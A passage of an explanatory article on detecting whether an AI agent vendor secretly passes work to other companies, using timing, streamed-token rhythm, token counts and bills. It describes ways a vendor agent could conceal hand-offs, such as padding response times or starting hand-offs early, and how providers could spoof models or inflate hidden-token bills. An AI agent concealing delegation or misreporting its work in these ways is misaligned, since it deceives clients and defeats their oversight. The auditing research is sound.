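# Detecting undisclosed sub-delegation by an AI agent from its inputs and outputs

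## What is undisclosed sub-delegation, and what can a client observe?

Undisclosed sub-delegation means passing on all or part of a task without telling the party who assigned it. Human contractors have long done this, and AI agents can now do it too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans work, calls software tools and carries out many steps with little supervision. An agent that receives a job over the internet can send it to another agent within seconds, and the customer sees only the finished product.

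Suppose a heat pump manufacturer, the client, asks an AI agent run by another company for a report on the European market. That agent, the vendor agent, passes the research to a third company's agent, writes up the figures and notes it gets back, and sends the client a finished report with an invoice. The company that runs the vendor agent is the vendor. The third company's agent is a sub-delegate, a term that covers any agent, model, service or person outside the vendor that the vendor agent passes work to. If nobody told the client about the third company, the sub-delegation is undisclosed.

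If a client's request describes a product launch, undisclosed sub-delegation can put those plans on the servers of a company the client has never vetted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concludes in its Opinion 22/2024 that, under European law, an organisation responsible for personal data should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, however low the risk. Processors should supply these details without being asked. No comparable rule covers a market report that contains no personal data, so in that case the client depends on its contract and on what it can find out.

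Agents can work together without revealing any of this. One way to connect them is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, more than 150 organisations support the standard, and companies already use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Under "Opaque Execution", one of the specification's guiding principles, agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This principle is sensible because A2A's backers include direct competitors, who would be unlikely to have adopted a standard that exposed their methods to one another.

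According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the client receives an agent card, which describes who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. The client also receives messages, a task with an identifier, a state and a history, and artifacts, which are products of the work such as the finished report. While the second company's agent gathers figures on heat pumps, the client sees the state "working", just as it would if the vendor agent were gathering them itself. Ghumare notes that A2A doesn't describe what the vendor agent calls inside its own process. The stable version added signed cards, which let a client verify an agent's identity cryptographically, but the signature identifies the agent that answers the request and doesn't show which agent does the work.

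*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a chain in which A delegates a task to B and B passes part of it to C. The paper gives several reasons why A often cannot monitor C, or cannot monitor it as closely as it monitors B. Without its own contract with C, A may have no right to inspect C's work. B may not want to reveal its supplier to A. The parties may use different monitoring protocols, and each link may have its own privacy terms. The paper proposes that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's performance, with a trusted third party certifying that B monitors properly.

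That would help a client whose vendor is open about its suppliers, but a vendor that wants to hide C can leave C out of its reports. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which each company's software signs a record of every output it releases. After an incident, an investigator could use the records to establish which company released a given output and whether the company above it in the chain had authorised the hand-off. Signed records are much stronger evidence than anything a client can infer from outside, but the scheme has the same limit, because the records exist only where the companies in the chain have agreed to produce them.

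Even full access to a vendor's logs may not be enough to establish who authorised what. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if logs do not record which delegation each action belonged to, two incompatible accounts of authorisation can fit the same logs equally well. (Their six-action example does not quite show this, because the two accounts it compares assign the actions identically, but the proof does not depend on the example.) The result concerns which instruction an action served, and a log may still clearly show that a request went to another company's address. However, the client of a vendor agent usually has no such log.

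### Five cases that look alike from outside

The heat-pump report could have come about in several ways, and the client would receive much the same document in each.

| What happens | In the example | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task goes to another party | The second company's agent writes the entire report and the vendor agent forwards it | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the task goes to another party | The second company's agent does the research and the vendor agent writes it up | Yes | Yes |
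| The vendor calls another company's model | The vendor agent sends its prompts to a language model that another company hosts | No | Yes |
| The vendor calls an ordinary service | The vendor agent queries a commercial search engine | No | Yes |
| A person does the work | A freelance analyst does the research | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions come from an older discussion of what delegating means. Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose work *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises, distinguished levels of delegation that run from merely relying on another agent to agreeing with that agent that it will adopt the task. Under the strict definition used here, sub-delegation requires that an outside agent or person takes on a piece of the client's task and has some freedom in how to do it. Under the loose definition, the vendor agent only has to rely on something outside the vendor to produce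 the result. Tomašev and colleagues lean towards the strict definition, because they treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility and authority and normally leave out jobs simple enough for a system subroutine. But they also allow that an agent may delegate to a specialist model with no notable agency of its own, so they don't separate the two definitions sharply.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and finds that nearly all of them rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the 30, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, come from the companies that make those models, but most other vendors' products work by calling an outside company's model. A client that adopts the loose definition will therefore find sub-delegation almost everywhere, and the finding will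 matter only if the vendor had promised something different. A vendor can also download an openly released model and run it on its own machines, in which case the client's data never leave the vendor and neither definition applies. The text would read the same as if the vendor had called that model on someone else's servers.

Search is a different kind of borderline case. A search engine returns existing pages, which the vendor agent still has to read and interpret. But some services take a question and return a written analysis. A vendor agent that buys such an analysis has delegated part of the research, whatever the service is called.

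The shopping app Nate is the best-known example of people doing work that customers attributed to AI. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, on charges of misleading investors about the company's technology. According to Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025), Saniger is accused of telling investors and customers that AI handled orders when people in the Philippines and Romania did. Such an arrangement is sub-delegation on either definition if the workers are outside contractors, but not if they are the vendor's own staff. Even with the vendor's own staff, a client who paid for automation has not received what the vendor described.

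Two further practices resemble these but are distinct from them. One is model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one advertised. *AgentTrace* (2026) calls this "model spoofing" and treats it as a threat wherever companies sell agents as sealed services. A vendor can do it without involving another company, for instance by quietly replacing its own large model with its own small one. Sub-delegation can also happen without substitution, when the vendor's agent and the second company's agent both run on the advertised model. This is probably common, given how few model families Staufer and colleagues found in use. It matters because most of the available experiments test which model produced an answer, and a client can know the model without knowing which company ran it.

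The other practice is a vendor's use of its own internal sub-agents. Many agents split a job among several helper agents under a coordinator, all run by the same company. Like an outside agent, the helpers take time, use computing resources and may write in slightly different styles. A helper differs from a sub-delegate in who operates it and who is responsible for it, and the report on heat pumps may show no sign of that difference.

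### What reaches the client

The client is left with five kinds of indirect evidence. It can measure response time, since a hand-off adds network delay and a wait for someone else's agent. It can compare the bill with the resources the work would use if the vendor did it alone. It can examine style, because language models differ in vocabulary, phrasing and layout. It can look at errors and tool choices. *AgentProv* (2026) draws on earlier findings that each model is systematically biased towards certain tools when several would work. Finally, it can look for outside traces, such as a visit to the client's own website from an address that belongs to neither party. Tomašev and colleagues call this last approach indirect monitoring, in which the observer infers what an agent did from its effects on a shared environment. It is less precise than asking for status reports, but it does not depend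 on what the vendor reports about itself.

The evidence reaches the client through several layers of software. A model inside an agent works with a system prompt, the instructions that the operator adds and the client usually cannot see. It also runs within a harness, the software that supplies tools and context and controls when the agent stops. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's observed response depends on all of these as well as on the model. A chain of agents adds more layers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to recognise a model by its behaviour, describes a workflow in which one agent rewrites the user's request before the model under examination receives it, and another edits the answer afterwards. Either agent can erase the pattern an examiner is looking for. In the heat-pump case, the vendor agent rewrites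 the second company's notes in its own words, so much of the second agent's style may be gone before the client opens the file.

A client can collect evidence by watching ordinary work or by sending test tasks. Watching takes few resources and doesn't alert the vendor. But real tasks vary, so a report may have been slow only because the task was hard. *ProbeID* (2026) also cites spoofing attacks, in which an attacker manipulates passively collected fingerprints, the repeatable patterns in behaviour that distinguish one model from others.

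A client that uses test tasks can choose the conditions. It can send the same request thirty times, or design a request on which two candidate models are likely to behave differently. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a tool, AgentTrust, that reads an agent's declared abilities and generates some requests that plainly fall within them, some that plainly do not, and some near misses. For a weather agent, a near miss might be a question about last winter's snowfall. In one pattern that Red Hat describes, an agent politely refuses an unsuitable request, but its logs show that it called undeclared tools first. A client that saw only the answer would find nothing wrong with the refusal.

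A test task may fail to trigger the behaviour it was meant to examine. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* gives the example of a probe meant to show how a coding agent reacts when a software test fails. If the agent never runs the software test, the probe yields no evidence of that reaction. A vendor might also recognise test tasks and do them itself, or sub-delegate only large jobs while the client's test tasks are small. Finding no sub-delegation in thirty short requests would then be little evidence about whether the vendor sub-delegated the heat-pump report.

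### The choice between "done in-house" and "passed on"

Statisticians would frame this as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, which the client keeps unless there is strong evidence against it, is that the vendor did the work in-house. The alternative is that the vendor passed the work on. The test could be modeled on audits of endpoints, the network addresses where models accept requests. As *AgentProv* explains, a method called Model Equality Testing compares a sample of answers from the suspect endpoint with a sample from a trusted reference. Its null hypothesis is P = Q, where P is the probability distribution of the suspect's answers and Q is that of the reference's. The test checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

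The template is harder to apply to sub-delegation, mostly because of Q. An auditor who wants to know whether an endpoint serves a particular open model can run that model and collect as many answers as needed. The heat-pump firm would need examples of work that the vendor certainly did alone, and it has no obvious way to get them. Past reports are not a reliable substitute. *ProbeID* notes that a software tool can match its own history and still differ from the version that someone originally approved. Similarly, a vendor agent that has passed on its research since the first day will match its own history. A difference from past reports shows only that something has changed. The vendor may have updated its model or added an internal helper.

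A test for sub-delegation can produce a false positive, which indicates sub-delegation when there was none, or a false negative, which misses sub-delegation that did occur. The significance level is the false positive rate that the client accepts in advance, and power is the share of real cases that the test detects.

Some invented figures show how these are related. Suppose the client knows that 95 of every 100 reports the vendor writes in-house arrive within 18 minutes, and it flags anything slower. Its significance level is 5%, because it will flag five of every 100 in-house reports. If 60 of every 100 passed-on reports take longer than 18 minutes, the power of the test is 60%, and the client misses the other 40. If it moves the limit to 25 minutes, it will flag fewer in-house reports but miss more of the passed-on ones. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the client needs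 better evidence, which it could get by comparing the average time of twenty similar reports instead of judging each one alone.

The 5% applies only to reports that the vendor wrote in-house, so it does not imply a 95% chance that a flagged report came from elsewhere. That chance also depends on the test's power and on how common sub-delegation is among similar vendors, which the client generally does not know.

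## Do response times show that work was passed on?

When the vendor agent passes the heat-pump research to another company's agent, the request and the returned notes have to cross the network, which usually takes a fraction of a second even between continents. The request may also wait in a queue behind other customers' jobs, and the second agent may then take minutes to read it, plan the research and carry it out. However, the vendor agent saves the time it would have spent doing the research. If the second company has faster machines or splits the research among several helpers, the client may get the report sooner than if the vendor had done everything in-house. The client therefore can't predict how much a hand-off will change the response time, or whether it will make it longer or shorter.

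Most of what researchers know about detecting an extra hop comes from computer networks, where relays pass on other people's traffic. Detection works well there, but most of the reasons it works do not apply to agents.

### Relays on a computer network

A proxy, such as a virtual private network (VPN) server, passes traffic between a user and a website. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) detects proxies by comparing two round-trip times. The website's server times a small message to the visitor's browser and back, and also times a ping, a low-level network message, to the address from which the visitor appears to connect. If the visitor connects directly, the two times are about the same because both messages go to the same place. If the visitor uses a proxy, the ping gets only as far as the proxy, while the browser message continues to the visitor. In the paper's example,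 someone in India visits an American website through a VPN server in Canada. The browser's reply takes 250 ms and the ping takes 35 ms, so the server infers a proxy from the 215 ms gap.

Ramesh and colleagues tried this on 210 direct connections and 964 VPN connections, some from their own test machines and some from volunteers around the world. With a threshold of 50 ms, they wrongly flagged two direct connections, a false positive rate of 0.95%. Their reported false negative rate of 2.9% excludes VPN servers within about 650 miles of the user and servers whose advertised locations were false. With those included, 136 of the 964 VPN connections, or 14.1%, fell below the threshold. The higher figure is probably the better guide for agents, because a vendor and its sub-delegate can rent machines in the same data centre.

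Other researchers look for relays by comparing inputs with outputs. Attackers often hide by logging in to one compromised computer and from there to the next, so that the victim sees only the last machine in the chain. Security researchers call the intermediate machines stepping stones. To find one, a defender checks whether traffic entering a machine or network has the same timing pattern as traffic leaving it. Encryption hides the content of data packets but not their sizes or timing.

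*Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026) uses a neural network, ESPRESSO, to match traffic flows that belong to the same chain. ESPRESSO divides 36 seconds of traffic into 30 ms slices, counts the packets and bytes in each slice, and turns the counts into lists of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to two flows from the same chain and different lists to unrelated flows. On chains built with SSH, a standard tool for remote login, ESPRESSO found 99.2% of the true matches at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Real stepping-stone chains are so rare that defenders need a much lower rate, and at one in 100,000 ESPRESSO found 71.0%. A change to the training raised this to 94.6%. All the traffic came from a simulator, so performance on real networks may be worse.

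ESPRESSO depends heavily on timing. When Mathews and colleagues doubled the number of packets by adding dummies, detection at the strictest setting fell from 71.0% to 49.6%. When they also delayed three-quarters of the packets by random amounts of up to a second, it fell to 0.4%. ESPRESSO found only 13.2% of matches, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, when tunnels hid the traffic inside DNS requests. Mathews and colleagues attribute this to the tunnelling tool, which sends data on its own schedule.

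A vendor agent resembles that tool more than it resembles an SSH relay. It reads the client's request, works on it for a while and then writes a new request in its own words. Even an observer who could see the traffic on both sides of the vendor agent would have trouble matching incoming requests to outgoing ones by timing alone.

Round-trip comparisons have a similar weakness. In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) studied residential proxies, which are phones and other home devices that relay strangers' traffic. They found that a proxy company could cut the share of proxied connections that such comparisons detect from 99% to 8% by rescheduling the traffic. Their own method for internet providers, which matches the traffic entering a device with the traffic leaving it, holds up much better. They also built a detector for websites, which see only one side of the proxy. It caught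 98% of proxied connections with a false positive rate below 0.2%, but the researchers had first collected direct and proxied traffic in a test set-up where they knew which was which.

All of these observers have something that an agent's client lacks: two measurements of the same path, a view of both sides of the relay, or a stock of known examples. The client would gain little by trying to copy the first of these, pinging the vendor's server and subtracting that time from the time the report takes. A browser returns a test message almost instantly (Ramesh and colleagues measured a median of under 1.4 ms when the network played no part), so nearly all of the gap between the two measurements comes from distance. But a vendor agent may work for fifteen minutes before it answers, and the subtraction gives the client no way to divide that time between two companies.

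Zhang and Choffnes (2015), in *Client-Side Web Proxy Detection from Unprivileged Mobile Devices*, worked from a position closer to the client's. They wanted an ordinary phone app to detect a proxy that a mobile carrier had put between the phone and the web, without access to the web servers or to records of individual packets. Carriers' proxies intercepted unencrypted web traffic but left encrypted traffic alone, so the app opened four connections of each kind to the same server and compared how long they took to open, using the encrypted ones as a control. Where there was a proxy, the unencrypted connections opened faster because the nearby proxy answered on the server's behalf.

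Even with a control, noise was a serious problem because many popular websites had servers so close to the phone that the difference was smaller than the normal variation. Zhang and Choffnes discarded the nearby servers and inferred a proxy only if the difference exceeded one standard deviation for 80% of the remaining sites. With these rules, they found proxies at five of 11 carriers. A client has no equivalent of the encrypted connection, because it can't order the same report twice, once through a channel where the vendor agent can pass work on and once through a channel where it can't.

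### A hidden second model

In at least one case, an unexplained delay led researchers to a model they had not known about. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, were measuring how well AI agents repair bugs in open-source software. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent worked inside a container, an isolated environment on the researchers' own system, and sent its requests to the model through LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards and logs requests.

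Many runs took far longer than they should have. An agent might issue tens of shell commands and lose tens of minutes, although each command finished in well under a second when the researchers ran it in the same container. This ruled out the software under repair as the cause, and nothing in the agent's transcript explained the delay.

Le and colleagues found the explanation when they compared the run times with the gateway's request log. A single run had sent requests both to Sonnet 4.5, as they had configured, and to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Code called Haiku before every shell command to check whether the command was safe. The researchers had not set up a route to Haiku, so each call timed out after about 120 seconds. Claude Code then allowed the command by default, and it ran in a few milliseconds. The calls to Haiku appeared only in the log entries for that model's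 exact name, where an operator would have had no reason to look.

The delay gave the researchers a reason to investigate, but they could not have identified the cause from it alone, because a slow disk or a stalled download might have added as much time. Someone who never checked the log might have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was bad at large projects, since the agent runs the most commands on those. Le and colleagues could check the log because they ran the agent themselves and its requests passed through their own gateway. A client whose vendor runs the agent would have had only the delay as evidence.

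The researchers could not switch the safety check off through the agent's settings or its instructions. They did find an environment variable that pointed it to a model their gateway could reach, and the extra time per command then became negligible. This is the most discouraging part of the case for a client. Claude Code was still consulting a model before each command, but nobody could have inferred that from the run times any more. The researchers had noticed a call that failed, and a call that works may be too quick to notice. (The case was also not sub-delegation on either the strict or the loose definition, because Anthropic makes both the agent and the smaller model. A call to another company's model would probably have looked the same from the run times.)

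### How many tasks would a client need?

A hand-off that takes minutes might be obvious, but one that adds a few seconds is harder to detect because agents' response times already vary widely. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured agents on three kinds of task and found that they spent 16% to 37% of their time waiting for tools. In a web-browsing benchmark, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds and the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. One slow web page can therefore take longer than a hand-off to another agent.

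A client can average out some of this variation by timing many tasks. Suppose the vendor agent's task times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and passing the work on adds 3 seconds. The client compares one group of tasks that the vendor did alone with another group that it suspects the vendor passed on. It wants 80% power at a 5% significance level, and the test is one-sided because it looks only for slower answers. The standard formula for the number of tasks in each group is

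n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the added delay, and z₁ and z₂ are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power, here 1.645 and 0.842. This gives 2 × 225 × 6.18 / 9, or about 310 tasks in each group and 620 in total.

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the delay. If the hand-off adds 15 seconds, the client needs 13 tasks in each group. If the second company's model is as fast as the vendor's and the hand-off adds only 0.2 seconds of network time, the client needs about 70,000.

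A standard deviation of 15 seconds may also be too low. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Bai and colleagues recorded a median of 34.7 seconds per question and a 95th percentile of 131.9 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, as waiting times often do, the standard deviation is about 47 seconds, and the client would need roughly 3,000 tasks in each group to detect the same 3-second delay. These were different questions, and the times for a single repeated question should vary less. But if the client repeats one question, the vendor may store the first answer and return it almost immediately the next time.

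The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the client sends all 310 in one afternoon when the vendor's servers are busy, the whole group will be slow for the same reason, and the client will have much less evidence than 310 independent tasks would provide. The client would do better to spread both groups over the same hours and days.

The first group is harder to obtain, because the client rarely has a sample of work that it can trust was done in-house. If the vendor had secretly passed on half of the baseline tasks, the difference between the two averages would shrink from 3 seconds to 1.5, and the client would need about 1,240 tasks in each group to detect it. If the vendor had passed on all of them, there would be no difference to detect, however many tasks the client timed.

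### Other reasons for a delay

Even if a client collects enough tasks to find that the vendor's agent has become 3 seconds slower, ordinary changes at the vendor could easily explain the slowdown. In *SPORK*, Bai and colleagues speed agents up by predicting the next tool call and starting it while the model is still reasoning. This cut the median time on GAIA from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. A vendor that switched off such a feature for maintenance would slow its agent by 3.5 seconds, more than the hand-off adds in the example.

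Load has similar effects. Network delays alone vary by more than the gaps that proxy detection relies on. Ramesh and colleagues cite a measurement study in which a fifth of internet users had extra delays of more than about 80 ms at least 5% of the time. A busy model server can add far more, because requests have to wait for a free machine.

Caching, or keeping a copy of a result for reuse, makes some answers faster and so makes the others look slow. Zhang and Choffnes used this to detect caches at two mobile carriers. A file arrived sooner on the second request than on the first, until the stored copy expired after about five minutes. A vendor agent that stores its web searches would likewise finish a second report on heat pumps sooner than the first, and slow down again once the stored results expired.

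A model's reasoning also adds to its response time. In one example from *SPORK*, the model wrote about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before it called a search engine. A harder question, or an upgrade to a model that reasons for longer, would delay the answer even if the agent delegated nothing.

A client could also look at how much response times vary. They would probably vary more for a vendor that switches between suppliers, or resends requests when a supplier fails, than for one that does all the work itself. But uneven load would also make them vary, and the client would need to know how much variation is normal for in-house work.

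Response times probably reveal work passed to a person more clearly than work passed to software. If a freelance analyst does the heat-pump research, a request sent on a weekday morning in the analyst's time zone might take two hours, and one sent late in the evening might take twelve. A client could look for this pattern by sending similar tasks at all hours, and would need only a few if the differences were that large. But response times would follow the same daily pattern if the vendor's own employees checked each report before delivery.

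A vendor could easily hide a hand-off. It could start the hand-off early, as *SPORK* does with tool calls, so that the second agent works while the vendor's own model is still reasoning. Or it could hold every report until exactly twenty minutes after the request. This delay would make in-house work look like the work it passes on, and the only drawback would be slower service. In proxy detection, by contrast, a visitor who delays the browser's reply only widens the gap and becomes easier to catch.

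### The rhythm of streamed answers

Total response time gives only one measurement per task, but many services provide more detailed timing. Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token takes a little computing time. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that most services send each token as soon as it is ready, so that users can start reading early. Anyone who receives this stream, or observes it in encrypted form, can time the gaps between tokens.

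Early work on these gaps was about eavesdropping. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) studied systems that speed up generation with methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. If a token is rejected, the system goes back to that point and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text, because more of the drafted tokens are accepted. After recording about 100 answers to each of two prompts, Carlini and Nasr could tell almost every time which of the two a user had sent, without reading the encrypted messages. These results came from open-source systems, but Carlini and Nasr could also distinguish some messages on ChatGPT and Claude.

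The rhythm of an answer depends on its content and the vendor's methods for speeding up generation, as well as on the model. The same model can stream a list of standard heat pump components quickly and an unusual market forecast slowly. If a vendor adds speculative decoding, the rhythm of every answer will change even though the model and machines stay the same.

Rhythm can still identify a model under good conditions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, and recorded all 60,000 answers. They reduced each recording to 168 measurements of packet sizes, timing and order, and trained a classifier to name the model. On average across the ten models, it correctly identified 97.7% of a model's answers (its balanced accuracy), compared with the 10% expected from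 guessing.

Those conditions differ greatly from the client's. The classifier had labelled recordings of all ten models and could only choose among them, so it could not identify a model as none of the ten. The models were also fairly small, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them on their own server. Pouryousef and colleagues note that their timing data cannot separate the time a model takes to generate tokens from the effects of the serving software and the way it divides text into packets. A client that compares a vendor's stream with recordings from the model's official service might therefore mistake different serving software for a different model. The client might also miss sub-delegation if the vendor and the sub-delegate use the same model from the same provider, because the two streams may be indistinguishable.

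Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded traffic between teams of two to five agents and the model they were using. From this traffic alone, a classifier could identify which of ten kinds of task a team was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still identify the task from only one agent's traffic. Someone able to observe the vendor's traffic, such as the company that runs its network, might learn a good deal about what its agent does. The client receives none of that traffic because it communicates only with the vendor's agent.

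How much the client can learn from the timing of its own stream depends on how the vendor agent uses the second company's work. If the agent forwards a finished answer token by token as it arrives, much of the original timing may survive, although the extra hop will blur it. If the agent waits for the whole answer and sends it as a file, the client has no token timing to measure. In the heat-pump case, the vendor agent writes the report itself from the second company's notes. Even a perfect test of the stream would identify the vendor's own model, because the second company had finished its research before the first word arrived.

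## Do prices, token counts and bills show it?

When the vendor agent hands the heat-pump research to another company, the vendor pays that company instead of paying for the model calls and searches it would have needed. Whether the client can see this change depends on how the vendor charges and how much detail it puts on the bill.

Most language model services charge by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of token that providers meter. Prompt tokens are the text the customer sends, and completion tokens are the text the model writes back. Reasoning tokens are the working some models produce before they answer. Cache tokens are prompt text the provider has stored from an earlier request and can reuse cheaply. An agent's bill may also list calls to models and to tools such as web search.

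### Tokens and calls the client cannot see

Much of the billed work is hidden from the client. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, analysed services that return only a final answer but charge for the steps behind it. In the four OpenAI models they tested, the hidden reasoning took 25 to 46 times as many tokens as the answer. A provider could inflate such a bill by using unnecessary tokens, tool calls or model calls, or by overstating their number. Sun and colleagues argue this from providers' incentives and do not measure how often it happens.

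Unlike inflation, which makes a bill too large, a hand-off may make it too small, because the vendor's own agent did less of the work. If the heat-pump report draws on sixty web pages but the bill lists four searches and 9,000 tokens, that is 150 tokens per page, and the vendor's agent can hardly have read the pages itself. Either someone else read them or the vendor reused notes from an earlier customer's report. This is probably the best evidence of a hand-off in a bill, but the client sees it only if the vendor itemises its own work and leaves out the second company's. If the vendor adds the second company's tokens to its own, the total will look normal.

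To judge whether a token count is plausible, the client needs to know what is normal for the task. Sun and colleagues propose two checks. In the first, the provider makes a cryptographic record of each hidden step, which an auditor can later compare with the bill. Like the signed records of delegation described earlier, this needs the provider's cooperation. In the second, the user predicts a reasonable range from the question and the answer, and queries any bill outside it. The range is hard to predict. In their own trial, a small neural network given only the lengths of the question and the answer came within 25% of the true number of reasoning tokens in 20% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject.

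PALACE, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, does better because it uses the text as well as its length. The provider first releases a sample of questions, answers and full reasoning. Wang and colleagues train a small language model on the sample to estimate the reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone, with a separately tuned version for each subject. A second small program picks the version that suits each new question. If the provider's count is too far from the estimate, PALACE flags the answer. The researchers tested it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, for which they knew the true counts. With a 3-billion-parameter estimator, the results were:

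| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per answer | Error in the total over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

The totals are more accurate than the single estimates because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. But a provider could still overstate its medical reasoning by a tenth and stay within the error. The error also depends heavily on the estimator, and with the smallest one Wang and colleagues tried, it was 56% for the medical total.

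PALACE would be hard to use on the heat-pump vendor. The vendor would have to release samples of work that it certainly did in-house, which the client lacks. Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on single questions and answers, while a research report may take dozens of model calls. If the vendor's token count fell outside the predicted range, the client could not tell whether a sub-delegate's model had done the reasoning, the vendor had told its own model to think for longer, or the vendor had padded the bill.

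In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed an audit to detect services that secretly make their answers longer. It needs no samples from the provider. The auditor asks each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that normally lengthens the answer. If the service is already lengthening its answers, the added request has little effect on their length. On four open models, the audit had an average detection rate of 85.1% and an average false positive rate below 2%. Chen and colleagues then tested 15 live services that sell access to GPT models, and the audit flagged seven. Six of the seven had the lowest score that triggers an alert, and the researchers stress that an alert is not proof of misconduct.

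The false-positive tests used only short system prompts that did not ask for longer answers. A vendor agent with legitimate instructions to write thorough reports might well set off the same alert.

Chen and colleagues also tried comparing the length of new answers with that of old ones from the same service, which is the comparison a client would find easiest. When they added the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this method raised a false alarm every time for one of the four models, and 26% of the time on average. A sudden increase in the tokens a client's reports use from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence of sub-delegation on its own.

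An auditor with access to the model can do much better. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), a trusted auditor knows the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The auditor uses these probabilities to work out how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write a given text, and compares this with the number on the bill. The auditor combined this evidence across answers and caught misreporting within about 70 answers, with a false positive rate below 5%. An ordinary client has no such access to a vendor's model. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows, for three recent schemes, that a dishonest provider can defeat billing audits that rely on the provider's own records.

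### Comparing the tokens sent with the tokens charged

The client can check the input token count more reliably because it knows exactly what it sent. It needs the claimed model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the model's official chat template, which adds a few formatting tokens around each message. Both are public for most open models. The client uses them to calculate the expected count for a message, sends the message, and subtracts the expected count from the number of input tokens the provider reports. It then repeats the test with the same message and with messages of other lengths.

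Suppose the client expects a message to count as 1,000 tokens, but the provider reports 1,240 every time. If the provider reports 2,240 for a 2,000-token message, the excess is fixed, and the most likely explanation is a hidden system prompt of about 240 tokens. If it reports 2,480, the excess grows with the text. The provider may be using another tokenizer, and so perhaps another model, or it may be overcharging. If the count for the same message changes between calls, the provider may be spreading requests over machines that it has set up differently.

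*AgentProv* reports a scan of this kind on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach models run by many companies. The researchers could work out the expected count for 84 of its 358 endpoints. They scanned the 75 of those that serve open chat models, sending each test message three times. The reported counts differed from what the model's official template would produce on 44% of the 75.

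This figure includes endpoints that reported fewer tokens than expected and endpoints whose counts varied. Only nine had a constant excess, which was 25 tokens at one endpoint, 12, 7 and 6 at three others, and one token at each of the remaining five. *AgentProv* treats all nine as signs of hidden prompts, but one token is too short for a substantive instruction and is more likely a small difference in formatting. Only four of the 75 endpoints therefore had an excess large enough for even a short added instruction.

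A steady excess is evidence that somebody added text to the client's message, but not that another party did the work. Almost every agent has a system prompt, so the client should expect an excess of a few hundred tokens or more even from a vendor that does everything itself. *AgentProv* similarly notes that the count does not show whether the provider has replaced the model. A perfect match would not rule out a hand-off either, because the count will also be exact if the vendor forwards the message unchanged to another company that runs the same model.

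The comparison also works much better for a single model call than for an agent, which usually sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If the heat-pump task starts with the client's 1,000 tokens and each of 20 calls adds 500 more to the history, the total input is 115,000 tokens. The client could subtract its own 1,000 tokens from that total, but it still wouldn't know where the other 114,000 came from.

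Cached tokens are another possible clue. A provider can reuse stored text only with the model that processed it, so a service that switches between models should have fewer cached tokens on its bills. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this at ten gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models. In a 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o, 48.7% of the input tokens came from the cache on OpenAI's own service, compared with 0% to 34.7% at the gateways. But a low rate did not show which model had answered. A classifier recognised the answers from the gateway with no cached tokens as GPT-4o's 90% of the time.

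### When the price looks too low

A client might also reason from the price. If the vendor charges less than the claimed model would cost, then something cheaper may be doing the work. To test this, the client needs an estimate of the vendor's cost. Lin and colleagues use the following formula for a single call:

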